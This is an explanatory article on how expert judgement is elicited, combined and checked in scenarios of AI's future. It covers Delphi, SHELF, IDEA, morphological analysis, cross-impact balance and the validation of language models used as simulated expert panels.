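# Expert judgement in scenarios of AI's future, and checking it with AI models

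## Why AI scenarios rest on expert judgement

A scenario describes one possible future as a consistent set of stated conditions. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios of artificial intelligence (AI) because they have to make decisions before they know how fast AI systems will improve, who will control them or what people will do with them. Most of the content of these scenarios is opinion, because the events have not happened and there are few records of anything similar. Scenario writers therefore ask AI researchers, economists, security specialists and practised forecasters what they believe. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining such beliefs, usually as numbers with stated uncertainty. In the past few years, researchers have also begun asking AI models the same questions, sometimes in place of the experts and sometimes as a check on them.

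### Scenarios and forecasts

The American strategist Herman Kahn did much to bring scenarios into planning. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described them as attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and insisted that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, likewise distinguishes forecasts, which give the outcome their makers consider most likely, from scenarios, which are alternative images of the future with no likelihood attached. A rain forecast is wrong if the day stays dry, but a flood scenario isn't wrong if the river never floods, because its purpose is to get the town to check its pumps.

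In AI, the distinction between scenarios and forecasts blurs quickly. The research group Convergence Analysis cites three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 20 years, and AGI in about five years. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The list doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, but a ministry that can prepare properly for only one of them will want to know which is most likely. Once somebody answers, the scenarios are being used as a forecast, and people disagree about whether they should be.

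### Four questions for an expert

In one hypothetical scenario, by 2032 AI systems do nearly all the research at the leading AI companies, only two companies can afford the computers this takes, and anyone can download the best models for free.

An expert might judge four things about this scenario. The first is whether it is possible, or whether anything known about chips, electricity or training methods rules it out by 2032. The second is whether its parts fit together. If the best models are free, it is not obvious why two companies stay ahead. Perhaps running the models costs so much that free copies help nobody, and an expert can say whether that is believable. The third is how likely the scenario is. Its probability cannot be higher than that of any one of its three conditions, because all of them have to come true together. The fourth is how much the scenario would matter, which involves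 both predicting its effects on wages or security and deciding how bad or good those effects are.

A scenario can be internally consistent and still be very improbable, and one with a probability of 2% may deserve more attention than one with 60%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, makes a similar distinction between scenario building, which maps the causal path from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which puts figures on likelihood and severity. According to the paper, writers on catastrophic AI risk have become fairly sophisticated at developing scenarios but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance.

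Even the question of whether a scenario is possible, which sounds the most factual, depends on judgement. Experts base their sense of what could happen on past events. Kahn pointed out that many sequences of events seem plausible now only because they occurred, and that future events need not be ones people have already learned are possible.

### Why past data do not settle the answers

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. Reactor accidents are too rare for that, so engineers break an accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a dead pump, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of this method, which still relies on expert opinion. A later assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts to estimate hundreds of quantities over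 several years (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

Risk is harder to estimate for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the reactor method assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. But a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended surroundings, its inner workings are opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Forecasters also like to start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event occurred, but Convergence Analysis observes that nobody can count how often humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI.

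Spending on computing hardware, the computing power used in training, and the resulting performance gains have all followed fairly regular trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rates the trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific predictions of dates as weak ones. But to get from a hardware trend to a scenario, someone has to judge whether the trend will continue, what abilities it will lead to, and how companies and governments will respond to them.

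Historical precedent leaves the same kind of gap, because the data do not show which precedent fits AI. Sarma and colleagues cite two figures: productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across American manufacturing after factories adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. They also cite the objection that sign-ups are a poor measure of deep economic change. A scenario modelled on electricity will be slower than one modelled on the spread of software.

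Expectations about a technology can also change how it develops. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were improving steadily became an industry plan. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the predicted pace. AI forecasts may attract money and talent in the same way. This makes past trends harder to interpret, since some exist partly because people expected them.

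The case for using expert opinion is modest, and doesn't establish that the opinion is good. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) argues that people plan ten to fifty years ahead whether or not they have a theory that predicts so far. Since they will use intuition in any case, they may as well collect it systematically from those who know the subject.

### Where the methods came from

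Gordon and Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, where both the questioning of experts and the writing of scenarios began. According to the magazine strategy+business, Kahn started there in the late 1940s with short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts in the early 1950s, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their procedure, called Delphi, has experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise. The 1964 study used it on 82 respondents in six fields. Its list of possible developments in automation included a machine that could understand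 a standard IQ test and score above 150. Scenarios reached business through the oil company Shell, whose computerised five-year forecasts showed steady expansion. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, partly to test whether growth could go on for ever. The exercise produced a harmonious "standard" world and a second world of shortages, protectionism and state control. Wack later claimed that Shell's 1972 scenarios had let the company foresee the oil price rise of 1973–74, and the method became famous. That fame is poor evidence that scenarios predict anything, because *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, treats the story as partly myth and argues that Shell also used scenarios to promote a future in which oil companies prospered.

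### Probability as a degree of belief

When an expert gives a 10% chance of something that has never happened, the figure is a subjective probability rather than a frequency. A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given the information they have. Someone whose probability for an event is 10% should think £1 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Subjective probabilities must also follow the rules of probability, so if exactly one of a set of scenarios must come true, their probabilities must add up to 1. Two well-informed people can follow these rules and still give different probabilities for the same event.

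In an early example from the RAND study, Gordon and Helmer asked their panel on war in June 1963, and again in January 1964, for personal probabilities of another major war. The medians (the middle answers) were 10% within ten years and 25% within 25. Of the experts who answered both times, none had raised the ten-year figure, and the typical cut was a fifth of the original value. The cuts apparently reflected a change in the experts' view of the world, since the historical frequency of major wars had not changed in those seven months.

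No war between the superpowers followed. That is consistent with a probability of 10%, but also with 1% or 30%. A single event can rarely show that a probability was wrong, so forecasters evaluate many probabilities together.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things a forecaster gives 80%, about 80% should happen. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes the squared difference between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages it over *N* questions:

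Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the forecaster gives a second event an 80% chance and it does not happen, the penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, but two questions are far too few to judge the forecaster. If the forecaster keeps saying 80% and eight in ten of the events happen, the average settles at 0.16 and the calibration is perfect.

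Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half of the events on a list happen, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not show which events are more likely. That person's Brier score is 0.25, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% for half of the list and 10% for the rest, and is calibrated at both levels, scores 0.09. Convergence Analysis cites a score of 0.207 for predictions on yes-or-no questions about AI at Metaculus, a forecasting website, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%.

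Scoring expert judgement requires outcomes, and the large AI scenarios have none yet. Sarma and colleagues stress that no one has a track record on the arrival of AGI, and that being calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will pass a certain test score by next year, does not guarantee calibration on long-term, vague ones. Some quantities will never have an outcome to score, such as Lorenz and Fritz's example of the probability that an attacker with stated abilities breaks into a defended target. One successful attack is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates, and the rate changes whenever the assumptions do.

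### What would count as validation

A language model is an AI system that its developers train on large amounts of text, first to predict what comes next in a passage and then, usually, to answer questions helpfully. Anyone can ask one how likely a scenario is and get a percentage with reasons in seconds, as often as they like. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes using a model to simulate a whole expert panel. It points out that scenario work relies on small, hand-picked groups whose consensus may reflect the majority view or the group's dynamics rather than the range of informed opinion.

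An AI check uses an AI model to test an expert scenario assessment. The check can validate the assessment only if it could have shown the assessment to be wrong. Suppose the experts estimate 30% and the model estimates 32%. This agreement may not validate the experts' figure, because the model may have learned from text in which the same experts, or their colleagues, give their views. This fault is known as circularity.

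Delphi studies had this problem long before language models existed. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions usually converge markedly from round to round. In the 1964 study, experts estimated when the use of non-narcotic drugs to change personality would be widespread and socially accepted. Over three rounds, their median date moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983, and the range of the middle half of the answers shrank from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer suspected that sharper wording had caused some of the narrowing. The experts agreed much more closely by the third round, but their agreement did not show whether 1983 was right. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, called the technique "scientifically unvalidated".

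Lorenz and Fritz, who run Delphi with language models in all the roles, think a model must pass two tests. Its estimates must be accurate and calibrated on comparable questions whose answers are known, and they must move in the right direction when relevant evidence is added or removed. Failing either test disqualifies the model. They treat agreement with human experts and sensible reasoning only as corroboration. Disagreement with the experts does not disqualify a model, because the experts may be wrong.

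One of their tests used CyberGym, a set of computer-security tasks with published success rates for 23 AI agents. They hid one agent's rate and had the models estimate it from the others. CyberGym came out after the training data of the two leading models ended, so those two are unlikely to have memorised the results. With the names of the agents and the task set removed, the correlation between estimated and true rates was −0.40, which is no better than noise. With the names restored, it was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is proper validation because the estimates could have failed, and did fail without the names, but it covers only a narrow skill. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agents were which, so the test shows that the models can tell stronger AI systems from weaker ones. Applying this result to the probability of a scenario for 2035 requires a further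 judgement that models good at the first task will also be good at the second. The objection that Sarma and colleagues raise about human forecasters applies here too.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes similar tests for a simulated panel, such as whether its estimates respond coherently when the attacker becomes more capable or the defences change. The simulated panel aligned closely with one of two groups of human experts. If the groups differ, this match cannot show which is right, and a researcher who had recruited only the other group would have reported a poor fit.

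How much evidence an AI check needs also depends on which question the experts were answering. If a model points out that two conditions of a scenario contradict each other, readers can verify this by rereading the scenario, so the model's track record hardly matters. If the model gives a probability of 32%, readers can inspect its reasons, but equally convincing reasons can accompany 10% or 60%, so the number is only as reliable as the model's record on similar questions.

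## Building scenarios from expert judgements

Experts usually give individual judgements, such as whether strict regulation would slow AI companies down, and analysts combine them into a scenario. Every method of combining them leaves some choices to the analysts, and readers of the scenario often cannot see those choices.

### Striking out combinations

Morphological analysis begins with a list of descriptors. Each descriptor is a factor that can take a few defined states. Regulation, for example, could be strict or light. A scenario combines one state from each descriptor, so the number of possible scenarios is the descriptors' numbers of states multiplied together. Three descriptors with three states each give 27 scenarios. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* uses 15 descriptors with three states each, which give 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 scenarios,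 too many for a person to examine one by one.

Analysts therefore judge pairs of states and rule out those that cannot coexist. Fifteen descriptors with three states each give only 945 pairs to judge, but ruling out one pair removes a ninth of all the scenarios, or nearly 1.6 million, even if the judgement is mistaken.

In practice, whether two states can coexist is usually a matter of degree. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible futures for human technology, includes a small example with economic, political and social descriptors. The researchers read a language model's arguments about 20 pairs of states, then rated each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They kept the pairs rated 2 or 3, which removed eight pairs and left three scenarios. This cut-off treated pairs rated 1 as impossible, although that rating meant low consistency rather than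 none.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis to build a set of AI scenarios published in July 2025. Its team listed 25 descriptors and cut them to nine yes-or-no statements, for example that AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. These allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team then looked for pairs and triplets of states to exclude, and described four. Applying only those four exclusions leaves 210 combinations.

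Most of the four exclusions have little to do with contradiction. The team excluded an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it predicted that governments would not otherwise give AI such priority. It dropped futures with neither automated research nor a reliable way to give AI systems their developers' goals because it thought the missing method would matter less without automated research. It also dropped futures with powerful downloadable models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Someone who sees only the finished set cannot tell whether a missing future seemed impossible or less useful.

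CFG did justify the remaining exclusion as a contradiction, but it defined a narrow lead in two different ways. It ruled out combining a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all competitors, with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. CFG's list of descriptors defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least a year. The exclusion makes sense under the first definition, at least if the front-runner is American. Under the second there is no contradiction, because an American company a year ahead of all competitors is also a year ahead of China. The exclusion affects 64 of the 512 combinations.

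The team grouped what remained into ten storylines and drafted them year by year. It then asked 20 outside experts, none directly employed in the AI industry, to comment on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, and the feedback led it to add an ending with a long standoff. But the experts were commenting on stories that the team had already built from its own descriptors. Two of the experts also came from the AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario supplied an upper limit for the team's estimates of computing power, so the comments were not entirely independent of the sources.

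CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings. The scenarios are organised by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

### Ratings of single conditions

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, did ask for likelihoods, and used a much larger grid. Their 14 descriptors allowed 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people they reached through online forums on AI safety, collecting 79 surveys on how likely the individual states were and 42 on their impact. Fewer people completed the impact survey, perhaps because it required more speculation and value judgement.

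The respondents rated each state separately. Kilian and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each pair of states, used an algorithm to group the pairs into clusters, and wrote scenarios from the clusters. Whoever runs the algorithm chooses the number of clusters, so the number of scenarios depends partly on that choice.

Averaging causes a more serious problem. A "fast takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in AI's abilities, had a likelihood rating of 45, and a wait of more than 40 years for general AI had 43, so a scenario combining them averages 44. If these were probabilities, the chance of both together could not exceed 43, and it should be far lower, because Kilian and colleagues found that the two ratings were strongly negatively correlated. The ratings are not probabilities, since those for the three possible waits for general AI (under 20 years, 20 to 40, over 40) add up to 151, although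 only one of the three can happen. They are better read as a ranking, and by now as a record of opinion in 2022, when respondents thought 20 to 40 years much more likely than under 20.

### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance asks the experts directly how the states affect one another. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the mathematics of the method, which dates from 2001. For every two descriptors, experts judge how strongly each state of the first promotes or hinders each state of the second, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The total push towards a state is its impact score:

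*θⱼ*(*l*) = Σ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*), summed over all descriptors *i* other than *j*

Here *zᵢ* is the state of descriptor *i* in the scenario, and *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*) is the experts' score for its influence on state *l* of descriptor *j*. A scenario is consistent if no descriptor is under a stronger push towards another of its states than towards the one it has:

*θⱼ*(*zⱼ*) ≥ *θⱼ*(*l*) for every descriptor *j* and every state *l*

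An invented example has three descriptors with two states each: capability growth (fast or slow), regulation (strict or light) and public trust in AI (high or low). Each influence needs only one number, because the opposite state gets the same score with the opposite sign. The two scores then add up to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends.

| Given this state | Push towards fast growth | Push towards strict regulation | Push towards high trust |
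|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | – | −2 | −1 |
| Slow growth | – | +2 | +1 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | – | +2 |
| Light regulation | +2 | – | −2 |
| High trust | +1 | −1 | – |
| Low trust | −1 | +1 | – |

The experts who gave these scores think strict regulation slows growth and reassures the public. They also think governments are reluctant to hold back a booming industry, which explains the −2 in the first row.

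Take the scenario of fast growth, light regulation and low trust:

- Growth: light regulation gives +2 and low trust −1, so fast growth scores +1 and slow growth −1. The scenario has fast growth, which fits.
- Regulation: fast growth gives −2 and low trust +1, so strict regulation scores −1 and light regulation +1. The scenario has light regulation, which fits.
- Trust: fast growth gives −1 and light regulation −2, so high trust scores −3 and low trust +3. The scenario has low trust, which fits.

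This scenario is consistent. Now take fast growth, strict regulation and high trust:

- Growth: strict regulation gives −2 and high trust +1, so fast growth scores −1 and slow growth +1. The scenario has fast growth, which does not fit.
- Regulation: fast growth gives −2 and high trust −1, so strict regulation scores −3 and light regulation +3. The scenario has strict regulation, which does not fit.
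- Trust: fast growth gives −1 and strict regulation +2, so high trust scores +1 and low trust −1. This fits, but one misfit is enough to make the scenario inconsistent.

Of the eight possible scenarios, the only other consistent one is slow growth, strict regulation and high trust.

Suppose another expert thinks that fast growth alarms voters about as much as it makes governments hesitate, and replaces the −2 in the first row with 0. In the first scenario, strict regulation now scores 0 + 1 = +1 and light regulation −1, so the scenario becomes inconsistent. Changing the −2 to −1 instead would have produced a tie, which the rule allows. With the score at 0, the only consistent scenario is slow growth, strict regulation and high trust, so one changed score has removed every future with fast AI progress. A reader who sees only the list of consistent scenarios cannot tell how close the decision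 was.

Real matrices are much larger. Fifteen descriptors with three states each need 1,890 scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels*, in which a language model plays the experts, handles doubtful scores sensibly. The panel gives each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, and a program redraws the whole matrix many times, varying the low-confidence scores more widely. The share of runs in which a scenario stays consistent shows how much it depends on particular scores. This only accounts for doubts the panel reports, so a wrong score given high confidence hardly varies between runs.

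Adding the scores assumes that the distances between them are meaningful. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) notes that the scores are ordinal judgements, which rank influences by strength without measuring those distances. The sum treats two weak influences of +1 as exactly cancelling one moderate influence of −2, and nobody has asked the experts whether they do. Stretching only the strong scores can change which scenarios are consistent, although multiplying every score by the same positive number does not.

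The analyst also chooses how to search for consistent scenarios. Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure that starts from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly moves its misfitting descriptors to the states with the highest scores. With the original scores, the outcome of starting from fast growth, strict regulation and high trust depends on the order of corrections. If the analyst corrects all misfits at once, the scenario alternates endlessly between two inconsistent ones. Correcting the worst misfit first leads to fast growth, light regulation and low trust, while correcting growth first leads to slow growth, strict regulation and high trust. The same scenarios are consistent under every version of the procedure, but the number of starting points that lead to each can differ. If the analyst treats that number as a sign of likelihood, the result partly reflects the choice of procedure.

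A scenario's consistency does not measure its likelihood either. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) distinguishes consistency from any probability distribution over scenarios, and describes one extended version of the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold". The method is good at reducing the number of scenarios to consider. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question, and only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinion are consistent. Both share a pattern that is hard to spot in the scores, in which two people's opinions move together although neither directly influences the other.

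### From a combination to a story

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both return an end state without the events that lead to it. Someone has to write those events, and *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* warns that a combination can pass the consistency test and still not make a coherent narrative.

Abdelwahed and colleagues automate this step. An analyst writes down which events are possible and which rules always hold, such as that only a united oil cartel can keep up an embargo. A program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events can lead to. Starting from the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, it found eight outcomes, which included all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. This result is less impressive because the researchers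 published their model in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened. Still, the approach lists the analyst's assumptions so that other people can dispute them.

### Splitting one pathway into steps

When the question is about a single kind of harm, analysts can follow one route from its cause to the damage and estimate each stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the formula:

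risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole chain of events succeeds × harm per success

For cyberattacks, the frequency is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year. In an invented example, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, or 200 in total. An attack has to get through three steps: getting into a network (probability 0.5), taking control of it (0.4) and disabling the backups (0.1). All three succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, so four attacks a year succeed. If each costs the victim $3 million, the expected damage is $12 million a year. If AI help raises the probability of disabling the backups from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected damage triples to $36 million.

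Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Attackers who have already got into a network are probably more skilled than average, so they are more likely than an average attacker to succeed at the next step. Errors also multiply. If all six numbers in the example were 50% too high, the result would be about 11 times the correct value.

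In this methodology, experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, combines the values, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible damages, which analysts use to estimate the probability that losses exceed a given sum. The experts first estimate the risk assuming little or no use of AI, then estimate how each factor would change if an AI system reached a certain score on a relevant test.

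This approach is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two experts whose total estimates differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about the backups. It also lets people see when a prediction was wrong, for example if someone predicted that damage would rise tenfold but yearly losses stayed flat.

The figures can rest on limited human judgement, though. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the methodology, used a Delphi study with cybersecurity experts for one scenario and tried language models as estimators to broaden its coverage. One expert reviewed each of the estimates without AI.

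Analysts also decide which pathways to model, by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack. The total excludes any pathway they leave out, however dangerous it is. The pathways they describe in detail may seem more important than they are, because people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one. The method needs a definite chain of events, and its developers do not claim that it works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market.

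### Who chooses the descriptors

Abdelwahed and colleagues observe that scenario workshops often keep only the two factors judged most uncertain and combine them into four themes. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy institute, built its 2026 survey this way. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be by 2035, and how coherent or fragmented international governance of AI would be. CFR had already named the four worlds that these axes create, calling concentrated capability with fragmented governance "Contested Hegemony", for example. Respondents could suggest further events in a text box, but they could not change the axes.

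Brandt and Segal's survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. More than 80% of respondents expected governance to be more fragmented than coherent. They were split on capability, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% diffusion, and only 10% answered near the middle of the scale. CFR suspects that one group expects advanced AI to stay expensive because progress will keep requiring more computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs to make it cheap. Brandt and Segal add that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently. One end of the slider stood for two or three actors and the other for dozens, so it is unclear where someone who expected eight should have placed their answer. The survey has no question that distinguishes between these explanations.

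The choice of experts also affected the result. CFR recruited mainly among its own members, and 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America. Of the 95 respondents aged 65 or over, 32% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, the majority would have switched to expecting concentration, at about 57%. Only 39% of respondents rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI, while 73% rated themselves as familiar with international relations. This background suits the question about governance better than the question about who will be able to build advanced AI.

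But the two axes probably shape the result more than any answer does. CFR told respondents that "advanced AI" meant whatever the leading systems could do at a given time, so the map doesn't show how capable AI becomes. CFG's Plateau scenario, where AI hits technical limits, and its Takeoff scenario, where AI speeds up its own development, could fall at the same point on the map, even though a government would prepare for them very differently.

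CFG made the opposite kind of omission. It wanted descriptors that vary independently, so it left out public backlash as a separate descriptor because it considered backlash "upstream", a cause of things already on the list. It left out job loss as "downstream", a consequence of them. Yet by CFG's own account, a backlash would make both an international agreement and a halt to the growth of AI models more likely. Without backlash, the list gives no reason why those two might happen together, and they look like separate choices. No consistency check can find this kind of gap, because it compares only the descriptors on the list.

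## Asking experts for probabilities

Once analysts have chosen the descriptors of a scenario or the steps of a pathway, somebody has to supply the probabilities. If analysts just email a few knowledgeable people, the answers depend on who happens to reply and how each person reads the question. In a meeting, the answers also depend on who speaks first. Elicitation specialists have developed procedures that settle these things in advance.

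Four methods of eliciting expert judgement are in wide use. Delphi is the oldest, and Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on AI's future. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, as a package of documents, templates and software. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) grew out of the Australian government's requests for better judgements about biosecurity. In Roger Cooke's method, the organisers also test the experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know.

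The table draws on comparisons in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) and *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a task-force report on health-care decisions.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Remote | Usually one room | Remote or in person | Usually in person |
| First answers | Private | Private | Private | Private, plus the test questions |
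| Exchange between experts | Anonymous summary of answers and reasons | Discussion led by a facilitator | Answers under codenames, then a facilitated discussion | None about the answers |
| Second answers | Private, over one or more further rounds | The group agrees on one answer | Private, once | None |
| Final result | Average of the last round, in the version for probabilities | The agreed distribution | Average, usually with equal weights | Average weighted by test results |

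### Experts and questions

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that credentials are a poor guide to who will estimate well. They use age, experience and publications to find candidates, but choose mainly by whether a person can understand the question. They also look for variety and aim for 10 to 20 people. O'Hagan prefers four to eight for SHELF, because everyone has to be heard in one meeting. He advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another participant.

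A remote Delphi can be much larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts to estimate how severe various harms from AI would be over five years, and 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This rule is easy to apply and defend, but if Hemming and colleagues are right, it does little to identify people who estimate well. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are even rarer than ordinary domain experts.

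A later reader must be able to settle the question. Two people could look at the same year and disagree about "Will AI incidents become common?" "How many serious AI incidents will companies report to the national regulator in 2030?" is better, provided the organisers define "serious" and name the document that will contain the count. Hemming and colleagues want at least two subject specialists, ideally from outside the panel, to check the draft question. In a SHELF workshop, all the experts must agree on the definition before anyone gives a number.

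The procedures differ on when experts should see the evidence. SHELF organisers send experts a dossier beforehand so that they don't rely only on what they easily remember. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background data until experts have given their first answers, because they may stick too closely to any figure in it. The timing probably matters most for AI questions where one famous trend line dominates the evidence.

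Experts also need practice, since few express their knowledge as probabilities at work. O'Hagan describes a failed first attempt by the European Food Safety Authority to run Delphi with probabilities. The organisers had emailed detailed instructions, but the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood them. IDEA organisers can set practice questions about the weather or share prices, whose answers are known within days.

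Cooke's test questions instead measure each expert's skill. Soares and colleagues describe a study of future antibiotic resistance whose ten test questions asked for the same resistance rates in past years. The results determine each expert's weight in the final average, and *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that a single expert often gets all the weight. For AI, organisers could ask about unpublished test scores of existing systems, but it is uncertain whether skill at estimating those scores carries over to a question about 2035.

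### Discussion, revision and the record

O'Hagan ran a SHELF workshop in July 2014 for a British project on the future health workforce. Five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. After a morning of training, each privately wrote down a lowest and a highest plausible value. A SHELF facilitator tests such limits by asking the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside them. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range. The five experts then divided their ranges into equally likely parts before seeing one another's answers and discussing the reasons for them.

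The experts could still hold different opinions at the end. The facilitator asked them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, and they agreed on that observer's probabilities. O'Hagan says that no group in his experience has failed to agree this way, but Soares and colleagues warn that consensus can make the final distribution too narrow. This may have happened in the workshop, where the group gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had individually put it below 25%. O'Hagan says he questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote the reasons down, so readers cannot judge them.

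Records of how experts' judgements were obtained are often poor. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service. Of these, 23 used numbers from expert opinion, but only four assessments gave specific details of the method.

In IDEA, experts discuss their answers to expose misreadings and share evidence, then answer again in private. They do not try to agree. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. Their average was 10.16 before the discussion and 0.32 after it, and the true value was 0.14. All the experts except one had started at 0.50 or lower, so taking the median of the first answers would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

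### From three numbers to a curve

An expert can give a single percentage for a yes-or-no event, but for a quantity, analysts want a probability distribution, which shows how likely the value is to fall in any given range. Experts can rarely write down a distribution directly, so they give a few points on it and software fits a curve through them.

In this invented example, an expert estimates how many serious AI incidents companies will report to a regulator in 2030. The expert would be very surprised by fewer than 5 or more than 200. The expert thinks the number is as likely to be below 40 as above it, so 40 is the median. The expert then splits each half into two equally likely parts, at 25 and 70. This gives a 25% chance that the number is below 25, a 50% chance that it is below 40 and a 75% chance that it is below 70. These three values are called quartiles. They are examples of quantiles,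 which are values that the number has a stated probability of falling below.

The analyst now chooses a family of curves. Incident counts cannot be negative but could be very high, so a lognormal curve, which has a long tail on the right, is a reasonable choice. It has two adjustable settings, one for its middle and one for its width. As SHELF's *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* explains, the software chooses the settings by least squares, which means making this sum as small as possible:

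Σ [*F*(*xᵢ*) − *pᵢ*]²

Here *xᵢ* is a value the expert gave, *pᵢ* is the expert's probability that the number is *xᵢ* or lower, and *F*(*xᵢ*) is the curve's probability of the same thing. The best lognormal curve gives 26%, 49% and 76% where the expert said 25%, 50% and 75%. This is a close fit, since a curve with two settings usually cannot match three points exactly.

The analyst then shows the expert that the curve implies a 5% chance of fewer than about 12 incidents, a 5% chance of more than about 145, and a 2% chance of more than 200. If any of these probabilities seems wrong to the expert, they revise the answers or try another curve.

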